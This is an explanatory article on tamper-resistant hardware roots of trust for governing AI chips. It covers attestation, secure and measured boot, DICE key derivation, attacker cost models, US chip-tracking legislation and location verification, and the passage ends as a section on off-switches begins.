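# Tamper-resistant hardware roots of trust for governing AI chips

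## What a hardware root of trust does in an AI chip

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a computer chip that all the chip's other security checks depend on. It consists of some circuits, the first code the chip runs and a few cryptographic keys. Phones, laptops and servers already contain them, and since about 2023 researchers have proposed using them to govern artificial intelligence as well. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU with a suitable root of trust could give a regulator evidence of what it is, where it is and what it runs. The GPU could also stop working when its permission lapses.

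Regulating an AI chip is difficult because it sits in the data centre of the party under scrutiny, which owns it, powers it, connects it to the network and can take it apart. For example, a company might install 100,000 AI chips abroad on condition that it keeps them at one site and trains no model above an agreed size. Inspectors would learn very little by looking only at the racks, but if they looked closely enough to learn what the chips compute, they would also see the company's models and data. A message from the chips would be cheaper and less intrusive than either kind of inspection, provided the company could not forge it. Two states that have signed a treaty but do not trust each other face the same problem.

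### Reporting and stopping

A reporting mechanism produces a signed statement about a chip. The statement may cover the chip's identity, its rough location (the concern of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025), the amount of computation it has done, or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A party called the verifier checks the statement, and people decide what happens next. A stopping mechanism, or off-switch, directly blocks or slows the chip's work when the chip lacks a valid licence or receives an authenticated stop command. A licence is a signed message that permits the chip to run for a set time or amount of work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes much the same distinction between "verification" and "operating licenses".

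The choice between verification and automatic enforcement matters most when the owner does not cooperate. If the company in the example unplugs its chips from the reporting system, the regulator sees that the reports have stopped and has to act. If smugglers have moved 500 of the chips to an unknown building, there may be nobody to fine. With automatic enforcement, those chips would stop working when their licences ran out, wherever they were. But licensing also gives somebody the power to halt a data centre, and a lost key or a late renewal could stop lawful work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that automatic enforcement is useful mainly where punishment fails to deter, as with terrorist groups or very powerful states. They also argue that chips set up only for verification would give states no new coercive power.

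### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Both kinds of mechanism use the same cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different value. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The full value is only 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. A regulator who holds the hash of the approved firmware can therefore recognise that firmware without storing a copy. When a chip hashes firmware or settings before using them, engineers call the result a measurement. This is different from metering, which means measuring how much computation a chip performs.

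A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. One scheme, RSA, works even with small numbers. Suppose the fleet's manufacturer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and wants to sign firmware whose hash is 4.

- To sign, the manufacturer raises 4 to the 7th power and takes the remainder on division by 33. The result, 16, is the signature.
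- To check, a chip raises 16 to the 3rd power and takes the remainder on division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash that the chip has computed from the firmware, so the chip accepts it.

If someone alters the firmware so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and the chip rejects the file. Anyone could work out the secret 7 in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no known method can factor in a useful time. Other signature schemes use different mathematics.

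To sign its own reports, a chip needs a device key, which is a secret unique to that chip. A regulator has no reason to believe that a given public key belongs to a particular chip, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a short signed statement that ties the public key to the chip. The regulator then needs only the manufacturer's public key in advance, instead of one for each chip.

To check a chip remotely, the regulator sends it a nonce, a number used only once. The chip signs a message containing the nonce, its own identity and its measurements, and returns this signed report, called an attestation, with its certificate. The regulator checks the certificate, then the signature, then the nonce (an old reply would contain the wrong one), and finally compares the measurements with a list of approved values. According to *Network Device Attestation Workflow*, a draft internet standard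 from 2019, the certificate provides assurance that the manufacturer verified the device's root of trust before shipping it. The certificate doesn't cover anything that happened afterwards. If the company extracted the device key from chip 41,207, it could sign attestations on an ordinary laptop and every check would pass.

With licences, the roles are reversed. An outside authority signs the licence and the chip checks the signature, so the chip needs only the authority's public key. An owner gains nothing by reading this key, but one who replaces it with their own public key can write their own licences. Designers must therefore prevent the key from being changed, which requires different protections from keeping a reporting chip's key secret.

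### Secure boot and measured boot

A processor starts up in stages. A small first program loads a larger one, which loads the next, until the full firmware is running. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. To do this, the first stage needs a trustworthy public key or the hash of one. If the device stores only the hash, the firmware arrives with the full public key attached, and the device hashes that key and compares the result with the stored value before using the key. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this arrangement.

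Measured boot keeps a record and refuses nothing. Each stage hashes the next before handing over control, and adds the result to a protected register. In many computers the register sits in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The register does not simply store the latest measurement. If R is its present content, m the new measurement and H the hash function, the update is

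R(new) = H(R(old) followed by m).

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious code that gains control at the fourth stage can add entries, but it cannot remove the entry that an uncompromised third stage recorded when it measured that code. To restore a clean value, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to it, which hash functions are designed to prevent.

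A designer may want both secure boot and measured boot. Suppose the manufacturer signed a firmware version last year and has since found a serious flaw in it. The signature is still valid, so secure boot alone accepts the old version unless the chip also checks version numbers. Measured boot lets it run too, but its hash appears in the next attestation, so the regulator can object. If the company writes its own firmware, measured boot runs and records it, but secure boot blocks it. An off-switch needs that block, because the firmware that enforces the licence must be the version the authority approved. Neither method protects the chip after start-up, when an attacker may still be able to exploit a bug in firmware with the right hash.

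### Where the checking has to end

Each stage is trusted because the previous stage checked it, but no earlier stage checks the first. Suppose the company replaced the first code on one chip with a version that loads unapproved firmware but records the hash of the approved firmware. The attestation would still carry the right identity, a valid signature and the expected measurement. The later stages could not expose the change, because the altered code controls which later stages run. Adding a circuit to check the first code would not solve the problem, because nothing would check that circuit.

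A chip's root of trust is the hardware, the first code it runs and the keys that everyone has to assume work correctly, because nothing beneath them can check them. NIST's guidelines give the same reason, that a root's "misbehavior cannot be detected". This limit applies only to checks the device performs on itself, so people can still study the design, take sample chips apart and watch the factory.

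Designers put the root in hardware because software is easier to change and because, as NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page explains, a software check depends on every component below it. They also try to keep the root small. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* argues that a smaller root leaves fewer parts that must be trusted without verification and fewer openings for an attacker. It also acknowledges that nobody can repair a root that can't be altered. A server has more than one root. Some machines contain tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, according to NIST's firmware guidelines, and the GPU, the main processor and the network card may each come from a different company. A claim about what the chip is doing can therefore depend on several roots at once.

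### When the owner may be the attacker

Ordinary chip security protects the owner. *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, an explainer from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, opens with the question of how readers can protect their devices. The threats here are theft, malware and tampering during delivery, and the owner wants the checks to work.

Some standard features make sense only if the machine's owner is trusted. Under NIST's firmware guidelines, the manufacturer vouches for an update and the owner permits it. The guidelines also allow a "secure local update", in which someone who proves they are physically at the machine can install firmware without the usual signature check. This is convenient for a firm repairing its own server, but in a regulated fleet of AI chips, the person at the machine works for the company that the regulator wants to check. NIST acknowledges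 that the feature exposes a device to rogue administrators and leaves physical countermeasures outside the scope of the guidelines.

Some commercial products already constrain the person who holds the device. CNAS cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and video games that use a TPM to prevent cheating. Its third example, Google checking the chips in its own data centres, is different because Google holds the hardware it is checking. Confidential computing is a closer precedent for regulating AI chips. A cloud customer's code and data run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The customer is in roughly the same position as a regulator, relying on an attestation from a machine that someone else holds.

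Even so, CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are typically not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The company with 100,000 chips is such an attacker. It could destroy 100 chips, or 0.1% of its fleet, in a private laboratory while looking for a method that worked on the rest, and it could keep trying for the chips' whole service life.

### Origins of the proposals

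Much of the present discussion goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit described a Prover, who trains AI models, and a Verifier, who wants to confirm that no large training run broke the agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Prover would keep enough records of each run to show an inspector how training produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock.

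Random sampling lets inspectors in such a scheme detect a forbidden run by examining a small share of the chips. If the run used 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 chips and each kept a snapshot, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. This depends on the firmware saving the snapshots, so Shavit wanted the firmware to be signed, but recognised that a Prover with physical access might defeat the attestation and therefore kept physical inspections in the plan.

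CNAS's January 2024 report shifted the emphasis to export controls and added an off-switch. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. They mostly lacked physical protection, which CNAS thought leading firms could develop in 18 months to four years. It suggested starting with firmware updates in the meantime, then making chips tamper-evident so that occasional inspections could find traces of an attack.

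The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew from an idea of David "davidad" Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, required that no technically viable method, including sophisticated physical tampering, bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), presented the device as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack.

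In the flexHEG design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. All traffic to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt, sign or block it. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processors can also combine their records so that a verifier learns little beyond the answer it needs. Suppose three enclosures contribute 2 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to one model. Their guarantee processors exchange signed receipts, add the counts to get 9 × 10²⁰, and issue a single statement that training took fewer than 10²¹ operations, so the verifier never sees the separate figures. Petrie and colleagues note that a real system would also have to avoid double counting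 and detect computation disguised as training data.

Dalrymple's original vision went further, with a device that would enforce rules agreed among many states entirely by itself, without telling any authority who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit what later rules could demand. According to the August 2024 memo, this would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent. Limits on future rules would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that had to be right the first time because nobody could update it. Nobody could justify fully trusting the enclosure until it had been tested in wide use, so occasional inspections would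 probably be needed, as in Shavit's earlier proposal, along with a register of owners and locations.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by purpose and readiness. Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring are usable now, and neither needs a new root of trust in the chip. Ansari rated on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature, but considers them the most necessary for verifying a treaty.

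## What the mechanism must guarantee, and against whom

A useful requirement for AI chips is a claim about the fleet that could turn out to be false. "Secure location tracking" is a poor requirement because nobody could show that a chip had failed to meet it. For the company with 100,000 chips abroad, the requirement might be that no more than 1,000 of them can leave the country unnoticed for 30 days. With the company's help, the regulator could test this by trucking 1,001 chips across the border, without telling anyone who monitors the reports, and seeing whether an alarm came within 30 days.

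### Putting numbers on the guarantee

The numbers should be based on the harm the regulator wants to prevent. CNAS (2023), an earlier study of smuggling, set the goal of keeping the number of AI chips smuggled into China each year in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI lab needs. It estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands a year if they tried. By that standard the sample sentence is too weak, because the company could lose 1,000 chips every month, or 12,000 a year, without breaking the rule. Counting losses over the whole life of the fleet fixes this. Once 1,000 chips have left in total, the regulator learns of any further loss within 30 days.

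Ordinary faults complicate the count. If repairs or network trouble keep 1% of the chips from reporting on a typical day, that is 1,000 chips, and a smuggler could hide a shipment among them. The regulator therefore needs a rule for missing reports, for example that the company must show an inspector any chip that has not reported for 20 days. If one in twenty of those 1,000 chips goes that long without reporting, the inspector has about 50 to check, which is manageable.

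An off-switch needs a different guarantee, such as that no more than 100 of the 100,000 chips can do useful work more than 30 days after their last valid licence expired. It also needs a second guarantee to protect lawful users, perhaps that no more than ten properly licensed chips a year will stop by mistake. The two guarantees conflict because a longer grace period after a missed renewal prevents mistaken stops but also gives a thief more time to run stolen chips.

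Each of these guarantees is incomplete unless it specifies an attacker. A fleet might meet the location guarantee for years while the company doesn't tamper with the chips, then fail it within weeks of the company hiring a chip laboratory to break into them.

### Three kinds of opponent

CNAS's 2024 report on governable chips, by Onni Aarne and colleagues, distinguishes three "adversarial contexts", each of which needs a different kind of protection.

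In a minimally adversarial context, the holder has little desire to attack the chips. One example might be a cloud company with a valuable reputation and many auditors on site. Signed firmware and secure boot are enough here, and the chip needs no special physical protection.

A covertly adversarial holder is willing to cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught. Examples are a company that would lose its supply of chips if caught and a state that does not want other states to accuse it of breaking a treaty. Chips held by such an adversary should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can find traces of an attack.

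In an openly adversarial context, the holder does not care whether anyone discovers the tampering. If smugglers have 500 chips in an unknown building, no inspector will see the traces of tampering. These chips have to be tamper-resistant, so that an attack is expensive, and preferably tamper-responsive, so that an attack triggers a defence such as erasing the keys.

Tamper evidence works only if inspectors look at enough chips. A random sample of 300 would very probably include an altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, but the chance falls to 14% if only 50 had been. Inspectors would have to examine nearly 6,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Seals and occasional visits are therefore much better suited to a guarantee that tolerates 1,000 altered chips than to one that tolerates 50.

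The context can also change after the chips have shipped. A company that behaves well for fear of losing its export licence no longer has that incentive once the licence is gone, and theft can move a chip from a cautious owner to a reckless one. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether the guarantee should survive such changes. If it should, the protection has to be in the chip from the start.

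### What an attack costs

"Tamper-resistant" means very little without a price. An attacker first pays for research, which includes engineers, laboratory equipment and the chips destroyed while looking for a method that works. Call this one-time cost F. The attacker then pays a further cost, c, for every chip to which the method is applied. Attacking n chips costs

F + n·c,

or F/n + c for each chip.

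Suppose F is $10 million, c is $2,000 and the attacker wants 10,000 chips. The attack costs $10 million plus $20 million, or $3,000 a chip. For comparison, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* valued 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $42.5 million in early 2025, or $25,000 each. The attack would add 12% to that price. The H100 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so anyone using the formula should put in the current price of the chip in question.

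A designer with a limited budget might make the attack harder to research or harder to carry out on each chip. The table shows the attacker's cost per chip when the designer multiplies F or c by ten.

| Chips attacked | F = $10m, c = $2,000 | F = $100m, c = $2,000 | F = $10m, c = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $12,000 | $102,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $21,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,100 | $3,000 | $20,100 |

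For 1,000 chips, the extra research cost is the better deterrent. For 100,000, the extra cost per chip is better, because it applies in full to every chip, while the research cost is spread over the whole fleet and adds little to each. With these figures, the two deter equally at F/c, or 5,000 chips. Suppose each unlocked chip is worth $25,000 to the attacker. At the original costs, the attack pays for itself after 435 chips. Raising the research cost F to $100 million moves that point to about 4,350 chips, still a small part of the fleet. If the cost per chip c is raised above $25,000, the attack never pays, however many chips there are.

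One way to raise c is to make failed attempts destroy the chip. If one attempt in five ruins a $25,000 chip, the attacker has to try an average of 1.25 chips for each success. Each success then costs $2,500 in labour and $6,250 in ruined chips, so c rises from $2,000 to $8,750.

The worst case for the defender is a class-wide break, in which one flaw or stolen key defeats the protection on every chip of a design. The added cost of attacking each chip, c, is then close to zero, and a $10 million discovery costs $100 a chip across a fleet of 100,000. The discoverer can also sell the method, so n, the number of chips over which the discovery cost is spread, should include every chip of that design in the world that someone might want to attack.

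The cost of an attack should be compared with what the attacker gains, which is not always the chip's price. Unlocking a chip that an off-switch has stopped recovers nearly the full price, because the stopped chip is worth almost nothing. A smuggler who defeats a location check gains only the premium that a forbidden buyer will pay. If that premium is $5,000, an attack that costs $3,000 a chip is profitable and one that costs $12,000 is not. A state that wants the chips for a weapons programme may accept a loss on every one, so the formula gives the cost of its attack but doesn't predict whether it will pay.

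### What US law asks for

US law currently controls AI chips mainly through export licences, which are government permissions to ship goods, not the licences that a chip checks. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also abolished an earlier scheme for approving trusted data centres. According to rebuilding.tech, part of that scheme required buyers to be able to verify that their chips had not left the destination country.

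The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), from May 2025, would bring back a duty to check after the sale, and for far more chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the defence bill passed by the House had no comparable provisions. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive then strengthened a bipartisan push to add chip restrictions to the final version.

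On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach the Act to the defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in the Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. They said the text had changed very little. The Act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

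The wording that Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June shows what the Act would involve. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It could take any of four forms:

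- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-based company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable (the bill calls these "attestations", but they are promises by a company and involve no signature from the chip);
- location checks in which a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal, or ping, using secure software or firmware;
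- anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and may waive them if, among other conditions, they would unduly burden US competitiveness.

Compared with the sample sentence, this guarantee is incomplete. It has no equivalent of the 1,000 chips or the 30 days, so a company could comply with an annual stock-take. Commerce would have to supply the numbers in its regulations. The bill's text has also become looser over time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirements, while later versions allow a year. She quotes the March 2026 committee text, under which the final rule "includes" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where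 it should be. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule only "may include" that duty.

Any requirement for tamper resistance would come later still. Within two years, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them "at-scale", which means estimating F and c as defined above. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms, or it could decide not to. Rehman calculates that better protection might be four years away.

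The Act concerns where chips are and does not provide for switching them off. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters to answer Nvidia's fears of backdoors, says the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. That overstates the June wording, which only leaves them out of what Commerce must require and keeps its other export-control powers intact.

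Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. He has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 that requires licences to operate advanced GPUs, with each chip's licence verified before it can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters earlier described a similar plan of his to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. The final text's choice between these would matter, because a chip that cannot boot is useless, but one that only cannot connect to an outside network might still work inside a smuggler's own cluster.

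Foster's proposal also has to work against a different adversary. Location checks can work if honest companies cooperate and dishonest ones fear discovery. An operating licence has to restrict a chip even when its owner has already broken the law, so it needs the tamper resistance that the Chip Security Act postpones.

### Whether the job needs new hardware

In a 2024 essay on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms, Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, urged policymakers to ask whether some other measure could give the same assurance before building such mechanisms into chips. New hardware is slow to arrive and does nothing about the chips that companies have already sold.

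For location, the case for doing without it is good. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that a software-only system looked feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over the 100,000-chip fleet alone, that is $10 a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method: a server at a known place pings the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Nvidia would need only to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

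The industry has disputed even this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Hoefer (2025) had already argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not viable and risked doing more harm than good. Foster replies that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its own location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. This makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. The objection that it is untested still has some merit, because a system that works for willing customers may not work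 against an owner who is trying to fool it.

Such an owner would try to extract the chip's device key. If the company ships 1,000 chips to a forbidden buyer, the chips stop replying and the regulator notices, which is all the sample guarantee requires. To avoid detection, the company must keep sending 1,000 convincing replies from the approved building, which it can do if it copied the keys out of the chips before shipping them. The "software-only" system therefore depends on hardware, namely the key storage in chips already on sale. The cost of extracting one key is c.

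Because of this weakness, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to drop the keys and identify each GPU by the physical peculiarities of its hardware. In small-scale tests, they recognised the same GPU again with up to 100% accuracy. Identification would be harder in a large fleet. If the method confused two chips once in 10,000 comparisons, checking one unknown chip against 100,000 stored fingerprints would produce about ten false matches.

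Inspections are another way to avoid relying on the chip. Rehman objects that the Act requires only "periodic" visits, because a company that knows the date can hide or fix violations beforehand. She wants visits to be random or at very short notice. If all 100,000 chips were in one building, unannounced visits alone could meet the sample guarantee, with an inspector checking 300 random chips each month, or 12 visits a year. If the company spread the chips over 50 sites, a random 300 would include chips at nearly every site, and the same assurance would take about 600 visits a year.

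*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing the accuracy, security and repeatability of the methods. It recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, because pings cost less than visits as the number of chips grows. A certified third party would run the servers, and one body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, but it expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. AI Frontiers similarly argues that an imperfect check can still give enforcement officers an early warning.

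That is probably good enough for the location guarantee in a minimally or covertly adversarial context, and it requires no new hardware. A regulator who gets a false reading from some chips can still send an inspector to the building. Foster's operating licence, or any other off-switch, needs something stronger because it has to work on smuggled chips that no inspector can find, against an owner with tools and plenty of time.

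## Finding the smallest part that must not be alterable

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs a lot of firmware, but any one guarantee about it depends on a small part of the hardware and firmware. To find that part, a designer can go through the components one at a time and ask whether the guarantee would still hold if the owner controlled that component. If not, the component belongs in the root of trust, where the owner must not be able to alter it. The other components can stay outside.

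### What a reporting chip needs

A regulator may want to know which firmware each of the 100,000 chips runs. The first code on each chip hashes the next stage before starting it. Only that code can read the device key, and the chip's signed reply includes the regulator's nonce.

An altered first code could hide which firmware the chip had loaded. It could also give away the device key.

The key also needs protection from everything that runs later, because measured boot lets the company start its own firmware, which could copy the key and send it out. Leaving out the key would be worse. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012), who describe a design for very small processors in *SMART*, point out that anyone can compute a plain hash, so malicious code could send the expected value.

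The chip must hash code before running it, because code that is already running could swap in a clean copy to be hashed. The chip must also run exactly what it hashed. Many processors read their firmware from a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and the company could replace that chip with one that supplies approved firmware to be hashed and different firmware to be run. The first code should therefore copy the firmware into memory inside the processor, hash that copy and then run it.

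The nonce keeps the company from reusing an old reply. The regulator chooses the nonce, so the chip needs no special part for it, as long as the signature covers it.

### Five properties of the attestation code

*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* (2014) gives a more exact version of this test. It treats attestation as a function,

Attest(k, s) = α,

where k is the device's key, s is its state and α is the token it sends back. The state has two parts, the verifier's challenge (such as a nonce) and the contents of the device. The verifier computes the token it expects and compares. To define security, the paper imagines a cheating device that can collect valid tokens for as many other states as it likes. The scheme is secure if the device still has only a negligible chance of producing the right token for the expected state and the current challenge.

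A device could cheat by forging a token, or by getting the honest code to produce a token that doesn't match the device's real state. To prevent both, the attestation code needs five properties:

- **Exclusive access:** no other code can read the key.
- **No leaks:** the code leaves nothing in memory that would help anyone reconstruct the key.
- **Immutability:** nobody can change the code.
- **Uninterruptibility:** once the code has started, nothing else runs until it finishes.
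- **Controlled invocation:** the code can start only at its first instruction. Otherwise malware could jump in just after the line that turns interruptions off.

The least obvious requirement is that the hashing code must run without interruption. Otherwise, if the code hashes memory in 100 blocks, malware in block 80 can wait until block 10 has been hashed, interrupt the code, move to block 10 and leave clean contents behind. The token is genuine and the hash matches, but the malware is still on the device.

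The paper argues that a scheme missing any one of the five is insecure, and that a sealed security module would also need all five. It acknowledges that other minimal sets of circuits might provide them.

El Defrawy and colleagues had already built something close to this by modifying open versions of two cheap microcontrollers. Their fixed code is 487 lines of C. A small circuit lets the processor read the key only while that code is running, and resets the chip if anything else tries to read it. Every reset clears the memory, so cutting the power while the code is running leaves no fragments of the key behind. The changes made each microcontroller about 10% larger, mostly because of the extra ROM. The larger of the two additions was equivalent in area to about 13,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 52,000 transistors, less than a millionth of the 80 billion on an Nvidia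 H100.

Size is therefore no obstacle in an AI chip. Protecting the root from the chip's owner is much harder, and both papers exclude that problem by assuming that nobody tampers with the hardware or deduces the key by measuring the chip's power use. The five properties are still necessary against a company with a laboratory, but they aren't enough.

An AI chip also needs a different kind of key from the one in SMART, where the verifier and the device share a secret. According to *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation*, digital signatures would need no extra security features, and their only likely advantage is that anyone could check a report. That advantage is decisive under a treaty, because with a shared secret every state able to check a report could also forge one.

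### How DICE ties the key to the firmware

SMART's fixed code runs whenever the verifier requests a check, and everything else on the device stops while it runs. On an 8 MHz processor, it took 287 milliseconds to check one kilobyte. A chip can avoid such pauses by doing the sensitive work once, at start-up, and then blocking access to the device key. But it then needs another key to sign replies after start-up.

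The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies a way to make one. The engine, known as DICE, runs first after every reset. It works in four steps:

1. It hashes the first stage of firmware.
2. It combines the hash with the device key, which the specification calls the unique device secret (UDS). The result is a second secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
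3. It blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands over the CDI.

The firmware can use the CDI to generate a key pair for signing. The specification offers two formulas for the second step:

CDI = H(UDS followed by H(firmware)), or

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware)).

HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The Trusted Computing Group notes that it protects the UDS better than a plain hash, which gives only about half as many bits of security.

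In an example with small numbers, the chip uses simpler arithmetic in place of HMAC. It raises the firmware's hash to the power of the chip's secret, divides by 101, and keeps the remainder. Chip A's secret is 7 and chip B's is 9. The approved firmware has the hash 12 and an altered version has the hash 13.

| | Approved firmware (12) | Altered firmware (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A (secret 7) | 38 | 45 |
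| Chip B (secret 9) | 18 | 30 |

The manufacturer has issued chip A a certificate for the key pair that comes from 38. If the company installs the altered firmware, the chip derives 45 instead and gets a key pair with no certificate. The altered firmware can't work out 38, because DICE locked away the secret, 7, before the firmware started. With numbers this small, somebody who knew 13 and 45 could try each power of 13 in turn and find the secret on the seventh attempt. A real secret of 256 bits has far too many possible values to try.

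DICE also limits the damage from a bug. If the first stage of firmware leaks the 38, the company can sign reports as chip A on another machine, but it still doesn't have the 7. The manufacturer can fix the bug, which changes the firmware's hash and gives the chip a new CDI. The regulator must then stop accepting the old certificate, because the leaked key still produces valid signatures.

The drawback is that every legitimate update to that first stage also changes the key. One patch would require 100,000 new certificates across the fleet. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of each UDS could calculate the new keys itself, but thieves could then steal the entire fleet's secrets from one database. A better design keeps the first stage short and rarely changes it. That stage can then certify keys for the later stages and include those stages' hashes in the certificates, so that updating them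 doesn't involve the manufacturer.

Engineers use debugging tools to look inside a running chip, so the specification requires that when debugging is on, any attempt to read the UDS fail or return an unrelated value such as zero. In the toy example, a secret of zero gives a CDI of 1 for any firmware, and no certificate exists for that CDI.

### Reporting how much work a chip has done

The parts described so far can prove which firmware a chip started. To report usage, the chip also needs a trustworthy meter. AI chips already have performance counters, which count arithmetic operations and data transfers to help programmers find problems. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can reset these counters. If the company reset the count before each report, the chip would put a valid signature on a false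 number.

SMART has a procedure for reading such a meter safely. The fixed code hashes the short program that reads the meter to produce a token, runs that program without interruption, and then computes a second token over the reading and the first token. This stops malware from changing the reading on its way to the verifier. The procedure doesn't help if somebody has already changed the number in the meter, so the counting circuit has to be inside the root of trust.

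The total must also survive a power cut. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and saves its total to flash memory once an hour. If the company cuts the power after 59 minutes, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations go unrecorded. If it always cuts the power before the hourly save, the saved total never rises. The chip can't save after every operation, because flash memory is too slow and wears out.

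O'Gara and colleagues suggest two remedies. A capacitor can store enough energy to save the total when the power fails. Alternatively, the chip can round its total up at every start. If it adds a full hour's worth of operations each time, cutting the power only makes the reported total larger. An honest user who restarts a chip 20 times a year would add at most 20 hours to its record, or 0.2% of the year.

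A monotonic counter can increase but never decrease. Without one, a reporting chip can prove what it has done since it last started, but not over its whole lifetime.

### What an off-switch needs

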